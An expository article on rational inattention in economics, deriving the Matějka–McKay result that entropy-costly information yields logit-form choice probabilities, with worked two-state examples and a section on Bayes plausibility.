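# Optimal information design under rational inattention: the logit-form signal and Bayes plausibility

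## A choice with costly information

Rational inattention is a theory, mainly in economics, of how people choose what to learn before they choose what to do. Most of the information relevant to a decision is often available, but people use very little of it because reading, asking and thinking take effort. For example, a firm choosing among job applicants could interview each of them for a week, but in practice it interviews them for an hour, with questions chosen beforehand. The theory treats the length of the interview and the questions as choices too, in which the firm weighs a better hire against the effort of finding out more.

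The economist Christopher Sims proposed rational inattention in 1998 and developed it in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), using a measure of information from Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication. Most early work dealt with quantities that vary continuously, such as a price or a household's spending. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay studied choices from a finite list. They found that optimal inattention makes these choices random, with probabilities close to those of the multinomial logit, a formula that psychologists and economists had long used on different grounds.

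### Two stages

The *state*, written ω, is the unknown fact that determines what each action pays. The decision maker starts with a *prior*, μ, which assigns a probability to every state. A very small case is enough to show most of what follows. It has two states and two actions, f and g:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of f | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff of g | 0 | 1 |
| Prior probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |

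For example, an employer might have two applicants, exactly one of whom would do the job well, and a reference letter that makes it slightly more likely to be the first.

A decision maker who learns nothing should take f, which yields 0.6 on average, against 0.4 for g. Someone who could see the state for free would always choose the matching action and get 1. Information is therefore worth at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

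An *information structure* is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. At the extremes, the signal reveals nothing or everything about the state, and many ordinary ways of finding things out lie in between. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, gives the example of a teacher with a new course, which is either good (two thirds of students like it on average) or bad (one third do). The teacher surveys a class of twelve. The survey has thirteen possible signals, from no students liking the course to all twelve, and each has a definite probability in each state. If the students answer independently, seven favourable answers are four times as likely when the course is good as when it is bad.

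After seeing a signal, the decision maker uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a *posterior*, γ. The posterior probability of a state is its prior probability times the probability of the signal in that state, divided by the overall probability of the signal. A teacher who began at even odds and counted seven favourable answers would now put a probability of 0.8 on the course being good.

Suppose the decision maker choosing between f and g now has a test that indicates the true state with probability 0.8 in either state. The test indicates state 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the posterior on state 1 is then 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.857. It indicates state 2 with probability 0.44, and the posterior on state 1 is then about 0.273. The two posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior of 0.6, as Bayes' rule guarantees. The best response is f when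 the test indicates state 1 and g when it indicates state 2, and the expected payoff is 0.8.

A weaker test, right only 55 per cent of the time, is worth nothing. Even when it points to state 2, the posterior on state 1 is still about 0.55, so the decision maker takes f and earns 0.6, as before. Information has value only if it can change the decision maker's action, but it can be valuable without fully revealing the state. Dean gives the example of a seller who can set a high, middling or low price and does not know whether demand is good, medium or bad. Without further information, the seller does best with the middling price and expects a profit of 1/2. Now suppose the seller receives one of two signals. One rules out bad demand without separating good from medium, and the seller responds with the high price. The other rules out good demand, and the seller responds with the low price.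 The seller therefore never sets the middling price. Expected profit rises to 11/6, so the seller should be willing to pay up to 4/3 for this information.

The decision problem therefore has two stages. In the first, the decision maker chooses an information structure, anticipating how each possible signal would be used. In the second, the decision maker observes the signal, forms a posterior, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The second stage is ordinary choice under uncertainty. The first stage is new because it lets the decision maker choose any information structure, at a cost.

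### Entropy and the price of information

The price depends on how much uncertainty a signal removes, which calls for a measure of uncertainty. *Entropy* is the usual one. For a probability distribution p it is

H(p) = − Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the states and a state of probability zero adds nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss, is about 0.693 nats. Certainty has entropy zero. The prior in the example has entropy −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.673 nats, which is nearly as much as a fair coin. A 90–10 distribution comes to only 0.325.

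*Mutual information* is the expected fall in entropy about the state from seeing the signal. In the 80 per cent test, the posterior has entropy 0.410 after a signal for state 1 and 0.586 after a signal for state 2. Weighted by 0.56 and 0.44, these average 0.487, so the mutual information is 0.673 − 0.487, or about 0.186 nats. The measure is symmetric, so starting from the signal gives the same result. The signal's own entropy is 0.686, and knowing the state would reduce it to 0.500.

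A particular signal can leave the decision maker more uncertain than before, but entropy cannot rise on average. *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (Dean, 2022) shows that this follows from the strict concavity of entropy, which implies that the average entropy of different posteriors is below the entropy of their average, the prior. Learning anything therefore has a positive cost, and only a *degenerate* signal, which has the same distribution in every state, has zero cost.

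The *unit cost of information*, λ, converts nats into payoff. The decision maker chooses an information structure to maximise

expected payoff − λ × mutual information.

Written out, with u_i(ω) for the payoff of action i in state ω, P(s) for the overall probability of signal s, and γ_s for the posterior after it, the objective is

Σ_s P(s) max_i [ Σ_ω γ_s(ω) u_i(ω) ] − λ [ H(μ) − Σ_s P(s) H(γ_s) ].

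The maximum inside the first sum solves the second stage for each signal. Economists often call this version, in which the cost is linear in mutual information, the Shannon model. In the running example, λ is 0.5, and the options considered so far compare as follows.

| Information structure | Expected payoff | Mutual information (nats) | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
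| Test right 55% of the time | 0.600 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.598 |
| Test right 80% of the time | 0.800 | 0.186 | 0.093 | 0.707 |
| Full information | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.337 | 0.663 |

At this cost of information, full information is still better than none, but the imperfect test is better than both. Moving from that test to full information raises the expected payoff by 0.2 but the cost by about 0.24.

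Behaviour depends only on the ratio of payoffs to λ. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on choices as dividing λ by ten, so a decision maker with more at stake acts like one for whom information is easier to acquire.

### Sims's proposal and the older models of information

Sims was trying to explain why prices and spending respond so sluggishly to news. Economists already had several explanations, including fixed costs of changing a price and delays in the arrival of information. Sims (2006) argues in *Rational Inattention* that these mechanisms reproduce the observed pattern (slow, smooth responses of one variable to another, along with choppier movements peculiar to each) only with elaborate additions that are hard to connect to observable facts. He instead modeled a person as a communication channel of limited capacity. In Shannon's sense,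 a channel consists of possible inputs, possible outputs and a probability of each output given each input. Its capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output that it can sustain.

The 2003 paper accordingly gives the decision maker a fixed capacity, which is a ceiling on mutual information. Most later work has used the linear cost instead. For a single decision the two are nearly equivalent. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, note that the solution has the same form under a ceiling, with λ as the marginal value of capacity. The two give different results when the problem changes. Under a ceiling, an investor who starts watching a market in distress must watch a healthy market less, and this shift in attention alone can spread trouble from one to the other. Under a linear cost, the investor processes more information in total, and the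 two markets stay independent.

Sims meant his theory for information that is already within reach and goes unused. He was more doubtful about applying it to costly investigation. If the odds are even beforehand, the head of a drug company gets one bit from approving a clinical trial and one bit from stepping outside to see whether it is raining. Sims did not think that counting bits helped to compare the two.

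Economists had modeled the purchase of information well before 1998, but most of their models gave the buyer few options. In some, an investor either pays a fixed fee to observe an asset's return or learns nothing about it. In others, the decision maker receives a signal equal to the truth plus bell-curve noise, and pays to reduce the noise. Buyers in these models can choose how much to learn, but have little or no choice about what kind of information they get.

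In the running example, suppose the decision maker can choose a test of any accuracy, provided that the accuracy is the same in both states. With λ at 0.5, the best such test is right about 89 per cent of the time and leaves a net payoff of about 0.723. The Shannon model also allows the accuracy to differ between states. Because state 1 is more likely, mistakes in the two states affect the expected payoff differently, and a decision maker who can set the two error rates separately does slightly better in this example. With more states and actions, a signal can differ from the optimal one in many more ways.

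Sims regarded this freedom as essential, and in his 2006 paper he criticised economists who adopted his measure of information but assumed that uncertainty follows a bell curve before and after the signal. That assumption is justified when losses grow with the square of the error, but it fails in his example of a person dividing an imperfectly known sum of wealth between spending now and later. With logarithmic utility, the uncertainty about wealth that the person chooses to keep has a long upper tail and approaches a bell curve only as information becomes nearly free.

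Matějka and McKay compare their model with one by Weibull, Mattsson and Voorneveld (2007), in which the decision maker controls the precision of a signal but not its form. With the form fixed, higher payoffs can make the states harder to tell apart and leave the decision maker worse off. In Matějka and McKay's model, the decision maker freely chooses the information structure, subject to an entropy cost, and higher payoffs never lower expected utility.

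Sims's examples concern continuous choices, such as how much to consume in each period. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) notes that a choice between separate options cannot fit the framework of squared losses and bell curves that he used, and so needs different mathematics. The logit formula applies to these choices.

### The multinomial logit formula and its two foundations

The multinomial logit model gives the probability that someone picks option i from a list when the options have values u_1, u_2 and so on:

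P_i = e^(u_i/σ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/σ).

The number σ sets how random the choice is. With two options worth 1 and 0 and σ equal to 0.5, the better one is chosen with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. This probability approaches 1 as σ shrinks towards zero and one half as σ grows. Researchers use the formula to model consumer demand, voting and the errors of subjects in laboratory games. Before Matějka and McKay, the formula had two standard justifications.

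The older idea, *random utility*, goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Each time a person chooses, every option's value receives a random disturbance, and the person takes the option with the highest resulting value. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) explains that economists found this appealing because the mathematics is the same if each individual has fixed tastes and the randomness comes from drawing individuals out of a varied population. Thurstone assumed bell-curve disturbances, but the logit formula comes from the *extreme-value* distribution, under which a disturbance X falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

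The proof, which Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits to Holman and Marley, amounts to a race. If X has the extreme-value distribution, then X = −ln Y, where Y is a random waiting time of the simplest kind, exponential with mean 1. Option i wins when u_i/σ − ln Y_i is the largest such sum, and that happens exactly when Y_i e^(−u_i/σ) is the smallest such product. Each product is itself an exponential waiting time, for an alarm that rings at rate w_i = e^(u_i/σ). So the person picks the option whose alarm rings first. The chance that alarm i rings at time t with all the others still silent, added up over every t, is

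∫ w_i e^(−w_i t) × Π_{j≠i} e^(−w_j t) dt = w_i / Σ_j w_j,

which is the logit formula.

Yellott also showed that, once people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs, no other distribution of independent disturbances produces the formula. The derivation therefore depends on the case for extreme-value noise, and Matějka and McKay find no clear economic or psychological reason for such noise. Yellott does offer an argument for it. Suppose a person chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among k identical cups or glasses of each. If the chance of ending up with coffee should be the same both times, the noise has to be extreme-value. This argument gives a reason to want the formula's consequences, but it does not explain where the noise would come from.

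In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the logit without noise, from a condition on the choice probabilities themselves. The condition is that the ratio of the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. With values 1 and 0 and σ at 0.5, the better option is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as the worse. Adding a third option worth 0 makes the probabilities roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, but the ratio of the first to the second is still 7.4. To derive the formula, let w_i be the probability of option i when every option is available. In any smaller set the ratios must stay the same and the probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of i is w_i divided by the sum of the w's in that set. Writing each w_i as e^(u_i/σ) gives the logit. Luce's argument needs choice data from every possible set of options, which are seldom available. *A Characterization of the Luce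 Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives conditions that work for any collection of sets. The axiom has been in dispute since 1960, when Gerard Debreu objected to what it implies for options that are near-copies of each other.

Neither foundation takes account of the decision maker's prior beliefs. In the running example with σ at 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 of choosing f in state 1 and the same probability of choosing g in state 2. These probabilities would not change if the prior on state 1 were 0.99, even though someone for whom information was costly would then hardly bother to check the state.

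## Why the optimal signal is a recommendation with logit probabilities

The Shannon model puts no limit on the number or kind of signals, so even for f and g the decision maker can choose from infinitely many tests. A short argument shows that the best information structure has at most one signal for each action, and each signal amounts to a recommendation to take that action. A logit formula gives the optimal probability of each recommendation in each state. Unlike the versions of Thurstone and Luce, this formula depends on prior beliefs.

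### One signal per action

Suppose the employer's test of the two applicants has three possible results:

| | Strong evidence for state 1 | Weak evidence for state 1 | Evidence for state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in state 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability in state 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Posterior on state 1 | 0.938 | 0.750 | 0.273 |

The employer takes f after strong or weak evidence for state 1 and g otherwise. The expected payoff is 0.8 and the mutual information is about 0.205 nats. Now suppose the tester reports both strong and weak evidence as "state 1", which gives the 80 per cent test again. The employer hires the same applicant in the same circumstances and still expects 0.8, but the mutual information falls to 0.186 nats. With λ at 0.5, the net payoff rises from 0.697 to 0.707 because the signal no longer includes a distinction that never affected the choice.

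Matějka and McKay prove the general result by contradiction. Suppose the decision maker takes action i after either of two signals, s and t, which lead to different posteriors. Replace both with a single signal r, which appears whenever s or t would have appeared. Its posterior is the weighted average

γ_r = [P(s) γ_s + P(t) γ_t] / [P(s) + P(t)].

Action i has the highest expected payoff under both γ_s and γ_t. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so i also has the highest expected payoff under γ_r. The decision maker therefore takes i as often in every state as before, and the expected payoff stays the same. Signals with the same posterior count as one signal, so γ_s and γ_t differ. Because entropy is strictly concave, the entropy of γ_r is then higher than the average entropy of γ_s and γ_t. The new information structure removes less uncertainty and has a lower information cost, so the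 old one was not optimal.

For a choice between two actions, a yes-or-no signal is therefore enough. Woodford (2008), in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment*, proved this for a firm deciding whether to review its price, and Yang (2012), in *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations*, gave a similar argument for a buyer deciding whether to accept an offer. Both also cover a decision maker who is indifferent after some signal and tosses a coin. The coin toss discards part of what the signal revealed, so a signal that gives the final recommendation directly, with the coin toss built in, produces the same choices at a lower information cost. Any randomness in an optimal choice therefore comes from the signal, which the decision maker always follows.

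With one signal per action, the information structure is simply a table of *conditional choice probabilities*. Write P_i(ω) for the probability of taking action i in state ω. The average of P_i(ω) over the prior is the *unconditional choice probability*,

P_i = Σ_ω μ(ω) P_i(ω).

Because mutual information is symmetric, these probabilities are also enough to calculate the cost. The mutual information is the entropy of the action before anyone knows the state, less its average entropy once the state is known:

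I = − Σ_i P_i ln P_i + Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_i P_i(ω) ln P_i(ω).

The decision maker's problem is then to choose the P_i(ω) so as to maximise

Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_i P_i(ω) u_i(ω) − λ I,

where the probabilities in each state are non-negative and sum to one. Signals and posteriors no longer appear. Nor does the problem need a separate condition to ensure that the decision maker wants to follow each recommendation. If some action j were better than i after the recommendation to take i, the decision maker could take j on those occasions. That would raise the expected payoff without adding to the cost, so the original probabilities could not have been the solution.

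### Deriving the formula

The standard method for a problem of this kind is a Lagrangian, which adds a term for each constraint to the objective and then looks for the point where all the slopes are zero. Let κ(ω) be the multiplier on the requirement that the probabilities in state ω sum to one. The added term is

− Σ_ω μ(ω) κ(ω) [ Σ_i P_i(ω) − 1 ].

Now raise P_i(ω) slightly and leave the other probabilities alone. The expected payoff changes at the rate μ(ω) u_i(ω). The slope of x ln x is ln x + 1, so the conditional part of the cost contributes −λ μ(ω) [ln P_i(ω) + 1]. The unconditional probability P_i also rises, at the rate μ(ω), which contributes +λ μ(ω) [ln P_i + 1]. Adding these to the constraint term, dividing by μ(ω) and cancelling the ones gives

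u_i(ω) − λ ln P_i(ω) + λ ln P_i − κ(ω) = 0.

Solving for P_i(ω),

P_i(ω) = P_i e^(u_i(ω)/λ) e^(−κ(ω)/λ).

The last factor is the same for every action. Since the probabilities in each state sum to one, e^(κ(ω)/λ) must equal Σ_j P_j e^(u_j(ω)/λ), and so

**P_i(ω) = P_i e^(u_i(ω)/λ) / Σ_j P_j e^(u_j(ω)/λ).**

This is the main theorem of Matějka and McKay. It holds for any λ above zero, and also when the state varies continuously, with integrals replacing the sums over states.

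The derivation ignored the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative. This constraint does not bind for an action with a positive P_i, because the slope of x ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so raising the action's probability slightly above zero is worthwhile in any state. An action that the decision maker ever takes therefore has a positive probability in every state, even one in which it is the worst available. Mutual information is also convex in the conditional probabilities, so a solution in which every action has positive weight is a global maximum. Actions with zero weight need a further check.

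In the running example, λ is 0.5, so e^(1/λ) is e², or about 7.389. The optimal unconditional probability of f is about 0.631. Then

P_f(1) = 0.631 × 7.389 / (0.631 × 7.389 + 0.369) ≈ 0.927,

P_f(2) = 0.631 / (0.631 + 0.369 × 7.389) ≈ 0.188.

Their average over the prior is 0.6 × 0.927 + 0.4 × 0.188 = 0.631, as it should be. The expected payoff is 0.881 and the mutual information is 0.308 nats, so the net payoff is 0.727. The best test with equal accuracy in both states gives a net payoff of 0.723.

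With the optimal signal, the decision maker picks the wrong action in 7 per cent of cases in state 1 and 19 per cent in state 2. A test that was right 88.1 per cent of the time in both states would give the same expected payoff, but it would need more information (0.316 nats). The optimal signal needs less because it lets more of the errors fall in the less likely state.

### Where the exponential and the weights come from

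Dividing the formula for action i by the formula for action j, and taking logarithms, gives

ln [P_i(ω) / P_j(ω)] = ln [P_i / P_j] + [u_i(ω) − u_j(ω)] / λ.

On average, the decision maker in the example takes f rather than g at odds of 1.71 to 1. In state 1, where f pays 1 more than g, the odds are 7.389 times as high, or about 12.6 to 1. In state 2 they are lower by the same factor, at about 0.23 to 1.

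With the unconditional probabilities held fixed, doubling the odds of one action over another adds λ ln 2 to the marginal cost of favouring the first action, whatever the initial odds. The decision maker raises the odds until this marginal cost equals the difference in payoffs. Because the marginal cost is logarithmic in the odds, the chosen odds are exponential in the payoff difference. The formula would be different if the marginal cost were not logarithmic.

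Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, put this in more general terms. Given any list of values v_i, the probabilities q_i that maximise

Σ_i q_i v_i − Σ_i q_i ln q_i

are the logit probabilities, and the maximum is ln Σ_i e^(v_i). Mathematicians describe two functions with this relationship as convex conjugates, which means roughly that the slope of one is the inverse of the slope of the other. The sum Σ q_i ln q_i has logarithms in its slope, so its partner has exponentials.

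To see why the weights P_i appear, rewrite the mutual information as

I = Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_i P_i(ω) ln [P_i(ω) / P_i].

The inner sum is the *relative entropy* of the choice probabilities in state ω with respect to the unconditional ones. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The decision maker needs no information to take f 63.1 per cent of the time in every state, so that behaviour has no cost. A cost arises only when the choice probabilities vary with the state. The optimal rule therefore starts from the unconditional probabilities and adjusts them according to the payoffs.

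The weights can also be read as adjustments to the payoffs. Fosgerau and colleagues point out that when λ equals one, the formula is an ordinary logit in which each action's payoff is shifted by the logarithm of its weight. For other values of λ, the shift is λ ln P_i. In the example, the shift is −0.230 for f and −0.499 for g, so the decision maker chooses as if following an ordinary logit in which f's payoff were 0.269 higher.

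The formula has two other consequences. First, only payoff differences within a state matter. A bonus paid in state 1 whatever the decision maker does multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Second, if each action has the same payoff in two states, the choice probabilities are also the same in both, because telling the states apart would add to the information cost without raising the expected payoff.

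Woodford uses the second property to show that the randomness in the signal must be pure noise. If one firm's signal were correlated with another's, it would carry information about the other firm as well as about market conditions. That extra information would add to the signal's cost, and it would be useless if the firm's profit did not depend on the other firm's price. So when many firms are in the same position, each firm's decision is random but the share of firms that review their prices is predictable.

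Yang's example with a continuous state shows what the formula implies about where people direct their attention. The state θ follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, and action 1 pays θ more than action 0. By symmetry, the decision maker takes each action half the time, so the probability of action 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−θ/λ)).

With λ at 0.5, this probability is 0.55 when θ is 0.1, 0.88 when θ is 1 and 0.98 when θ is 2. Mistakes become rarer as the loss from making them grows. Yang treats the slope of the curve as a measure of attention. The curve is steepest around zero, where the sign of θ decides which action is better, and nearly flat in the tails. There, the decision maker learns that θ is large but has little interest in how large it is.

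### Choosing the weights

The formula does not by itself determine the weights. Setting P_f to 1 satisfies it, since the decision maker then takes f in every state and f's average frequency is indeed 1. Setting P_f to 0 satisfies it too. To find the best weights, substitute the formula back into the objective. Write Z(ω) for the denominator, Σ_j P_j e^(u_j(ω)/λ). Taking logarithms of the formula gives

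λ ln [P_i(ω) / P_i] = u_i(ω) − λ ln Z(ω).

The left side is the cost that action i contributes in state ω. Subtracting it from the payoff u_i(ω) leaves λ ln Z(ω), which is the same for every action. The decision maker's net payoff is therefore the average of this quantity over the states, and the remaining problem is to choose weights that maximise

Σ_ω μ(ω) λ ln [ Σ_j P_j e^(u_j(ω)/λ) ],

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

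This is a much smaller problem. With three actions and a hundred states, the original version has 200 free probabilities and the reduced version has two. The new objective is also concave in the weights, since it is an average of logarithms of weighted sums, so it has no misleading local peaks. In the running example it is a function of P_f alone:

| Weight on f | 0 | 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
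| Reduced objective | 0.400 | 0.717 | 0.727 | 0.708 | 0.600 |

The values at the two ends are the payoffs from always taking g and always taking f.

At the best weight, the resulting choice probabilities average to the weight itself, but at any other weight strictly between 0 and 1 they do not. For example, a weight of 0.5 on f gives the ordinary logit probabilities, 0.881 in state 1 and 0.119 in state 2, which average to 0.576. The reduced objective measures the information cost relative to the weight instead of this average, so it overstates the cost and gives a net payoff of 0.717 when the true value is 0.723.

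The slope of the reduced objective gives a condition for the best weights. Raising P_i adds to the objective at the rate

λ Σ_ω μ(ω) e^(u_i(ω)/λ) / Z(ω).

For all actions with positive weight, these rates must be equal, or the decision maker could gain by moving weight from one action to another. Multiplying each rate by P_i and adding over the actions gives λ, because the numerators then add up to Z(ω). The common rate must therefore be λ itself, so that

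Σ_ω μ(ω) e^(u_i(ω)/λ) / Z(ω) = 1 for every action with P_i > 0.

Matějka and McKay call this the *normalisation condition*. The ratio inside the sum equals P_i(ω)/P_i, which is how often the decision maker takes action i in state ω relative to how often they take it on average. The condition requires this ratio to average one over the states. In the example, the terms for f are 0.881 in state 1 and 0.119 in state 2, and the terms for g are 0.119 and 0.881. By Bayes' rule, these terms are also the posteriors after each recommendation, and the weight of 0.631 can be found more directly from them.

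The weights generally have no explicit formula, so most larger problems need numerical methods. A solution always exists, but it may not be unique. For instance, if two actions have the same payoff in every state, the decision maker can divide their combined probability between them in any way. Matějka and McKay show that when there are several solutions, the decision maker could give up at least one action without loss, and that repeating this step eventually leaves a problem with a single solution.

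### When the weights are equal

When the weights are equal, they cancel and leave the ordinary logit formula. Matějka and McKay show that this happens when the actions are interchangeable under the prior, meaning that exchanging the labels of any of the actions leaves the joint distribution of their payoffs unchanged. This condition holds, for example, for an employer who knows nothing that would distinguish one applicant from another.

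The proof rests on symmetry. Suppose the best weights for three interchangeable actions were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Relabelling the actions does not change the problem, so 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would be just as good, and so would every other ordering. But the solution is unique if the actions sometimes differ in payoff, and only equal weights stay the same under every reordering. So each action has weight 1/N, where N is the number of actions, and

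P_i(ω) = e^(u_i(ω)/λ) / Σ_j e^(u_j(ω)/λ).

The noise parameter σ of the standard model is now the unit cost of information. If the prior in the running example were 50–50, the decision maker would choose correctly with probability 0.881 in both states.

As long as the actions are interchangeable, nothing else about the prior affects these probabilities. If only the first of three applicants would do the job well and λ is 0.5, the employer hires that applicant with probability e² / (e² + 2), or about 0.79. This probability is the same whether the employer knew beforehand that exactly one applicant was suitable or thought that each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being suitable. With a fixed test, a change in the prior would alter the posteriors and hence the choices. Here the employer also changes the test, and the two effects offset each other.

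This gives the logit a third foundation, alongside random utility and Luce's axiom. It relies on the entropy cost rather than on an assumption that noise follows an extreme-value distribution, because the noise comes from the decision maker's choice of what to learn. The standard formula also requires interchangeable actions, so it would not apply to a shopper choosing between a familiar brand and an unknown one.

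### Changing the price or fixing the quantity

The table shows how the running example changes with the unit cost of information.

| λ | P_f | P_f(1) | P_f(2) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.604 | 0.988 | 0.027 | 0.583 |
| 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.927 | 0.188 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.482 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.908 | 0.942 | 0.857 | 0.010 |

As λ falls towards zero, the term for the highest payoff in each state dominates the sum in the denominator, and the decision maker almost always takes the best action. At zero, information is free and the prior no longer matters. As λ grows, the exponentials all approach one and the choice depends less and less on the state. The decision maker can reach a point, even at a finite λ, where they always take the action with the highest expected payoff under the prior.

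In the ordinary logit with two options, more noise always makes the better option less likely. In the table, however, the probability of taking f in state 1 falls from 0.988 to 0.873 and then rises again as the cost of information increases. When that cost is high, the decision maker relies more on the prior, which favours f, and so is right more often in state 1 but wrong most of the time in state 2.

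Only the ratio of payoffs to λ matters, so the row for λ = 0.25 also describes a decision maker with λ = 0.5 who gains 2 rather than 1 from the right choice. Higher stakes change the weights as well as the exponentials, so one cannot assume that weights estimated at low stakes still hold at higher stakes.

The derivation also shows why Sims's fixed capacity leads to the same formula. With a ceiling on mutual information, the Lagrangian subtracts a multiplier times the mutual information. The multiplier takes the place of λ in the original objective, so λ becomes the shadow price of capacity. In the example, a ceiling of 0.308 nats leads to the same choices as λ = 0.5, and a ceiling of 0.091 nats to the same as λ = 1. A ceiling above 0.673 nats, the entropy of the prior, does not bind, so the shadow price is zero.

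Now suppose both payoffs of 1 rise to 2. A decision maker who faces a price of 0.5 per nat acquires 0.583 nats instead of 0.308. One limited to 0.308 nats makes the same choices as before, and only the shadow price changes, from 0.5 to 1. Woodford prefers the version with a price because people have far more attention than they give to any one task and could give a task more if it were important enough. The price then represents the value of attention in other uses. Matějka and McKay add that the formula still holds if the total cost rises nonlinearly with mutual information, with λ equal to the marginal cost at the optimum.

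### Earlier appearances of the formula

The same mathematics had appeared several times before, in answer to different questions. Claude Shannon derived it in 1959 for an engineering problem called rate distortion. A sender describes a source of random symbols to a receiver, using as little information as possible while keeping the average error (the distortion) below a given level. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, solve this with a Lagrangian and derive the weighted logit formula and the normalisation condition. In their version, distortion replaces negative payoff, and the multiplier on distortion corresponds to 1/λ.

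The running example is one of their textbook cases. For a source with two symbols, the least information needed to keep the error rate at D is the entropy of the source minus the entropy of a distribution with probabilities D and 1 − D. With a 60–40 source and an error rate of 0.119, this is 0.673 − 0.365, or 0.308 nats.

Shannon's result applies to long sequences of symbols that the sender encodes together, which is more efficient than encoding them one at a time. In Cover and Thomas's example, a normally distributed quantity is described with one bit per value. Encoding each value separately leaves an average squared error of about 36 per cent of the variance at best, while encoding long blocks can bring it down towards 25 per cent. An employer with one post to fill has no such sequence to encode. Shannon's theorem therefore does not show that a single decision must cost λ times mutual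 information, and that cost needs another justification.

Matějka and McKay also mention the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who in 1957 used information theory to reinterpret statistical mechanics. Jaynes looked for the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with a known average, such as the average energy of a gas. In the solution, each state's probability is proportional to an exponential of its energy. This has the form of a logit, but Jaynes's problem is about what to believe on limited evidence, and no one in it chooses an action or acquires information.

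In a more closely related model, people know which option is best but have trouble carrying out their choice. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, assume that implementing a desired outcome takes effort and obtain the multinomial logit as a special case. Matějka and McKay explain that in this model, and in related work by Dale Stahl (1990), a person incurs a penalty for departing from default choice probabilities. If the default gives every option the same probability, the result is the standard logit.

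The penalty is again a relative entropy, so for each state this is the same problem that the inattentive decision maker solves once the weights are given. Mattsson and Weibull take the default as given, whereas in the Shannon model it is the average of the decision maker's own choices and so depends on the prior. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) combines the two. Its decision maker is penalized both for mutual information and for average choices that depart from a fixed default φ. The weight on action i becomes φ_i^α P_i^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and α = 0 gives the Shannon model.

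Woodford's unfinished 2008 paper came closest. A firm must decide whether to pay a fixed cost to review its price, without knowing how far the price has drifted from the best one. The firm maximises the expected gain from reviews less λ times mutual information, and the log-odds of a review equal their baseline value plus the gain divided by λ. Any action the firm sometimes takes has a positive probability in every state, so the firm will occasionally review a price that is already right. If the fixed cost of a review equals λ and the firm reviews its price in 10 per cent of periods on average, it does so in about 4 per cent of periods when the price is exactly right.

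Woodford developed the application in *Information-Constrained State-Dependent Pricing* (2009), whose model has two standard models of price-setting as limiting cases. When the cost of information is zero, firms review their prices exactly when market conditions justify it. As the cost grows without limit, the model approaches Guillermo Calvo's, in which the chance of a review does not depend on market conditions. Matějka and McKay extended the analysis from two actions to any finite number and worked out how the weights depend on the prior.

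## How Bayes plausibility fixes beliefs and choice frequencies

Matějka and McKay treat the choice probabilities as the unknowns and leave the weights to a second maximisation. In Caplin and Dean's *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (2013), the decision maker instead chooses posteriors, and the choice probabilities then follow from Bayes' rule. Both methods give the same solution, but choosing posteriors lets us draw the problem and solve small cases by hand.

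Since each signal recommends a different action, a plan consists of a list of actions, a posterior γ_i for each of them, and the frequency P_i with which the decision maker reaches that posterior and takes the action (the weight in the logit formula). Posteriors and frequencies must together satisfy *Bayes plausibility*:

Σ_i P_i γ_i(ω) = μ(ω) in every state ω.

The posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, must average to the prior.

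### Which posteriors are possible

Every information structure satisfies Bayes plausibility, because Bayes' rule only divides each state's prior probability among the signals. Conversely, any set of posteriors whose frequency-weighted average equals the prior comes from some information structure, so the decision maker faces no other restriction on beliefs.

The proof constructs the information structure. Take posteriors γ_s with frequencies P(s) that average to the prior, and let signal s appear in state ω with probability

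P(s | ω) = P(s) γ_s(ω) / μ(ω).

In each state these probabilities sum to one, because Σ_s P(s) γ_s(ω) equals μ(ω). Averaging over the states gives Σ_ω P(s) γ_s(ω), which equals P(s), so each signal has the intended frequency. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after s is μ(ω) P(s | ω) / P(s), which equals γ_s(ω).

For example, suppose the employer wants to end up with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3 that the first applicant is the suitable one. The prior of 0.6 is halfway between them, so each posterior must arise half the time. The construction gives a test that favours the first applicant with probability 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.75 in state 1 and 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.125 in state 2. No test could have 0.9 and 0.7 as its only possible posteriors, because both are above the prior.

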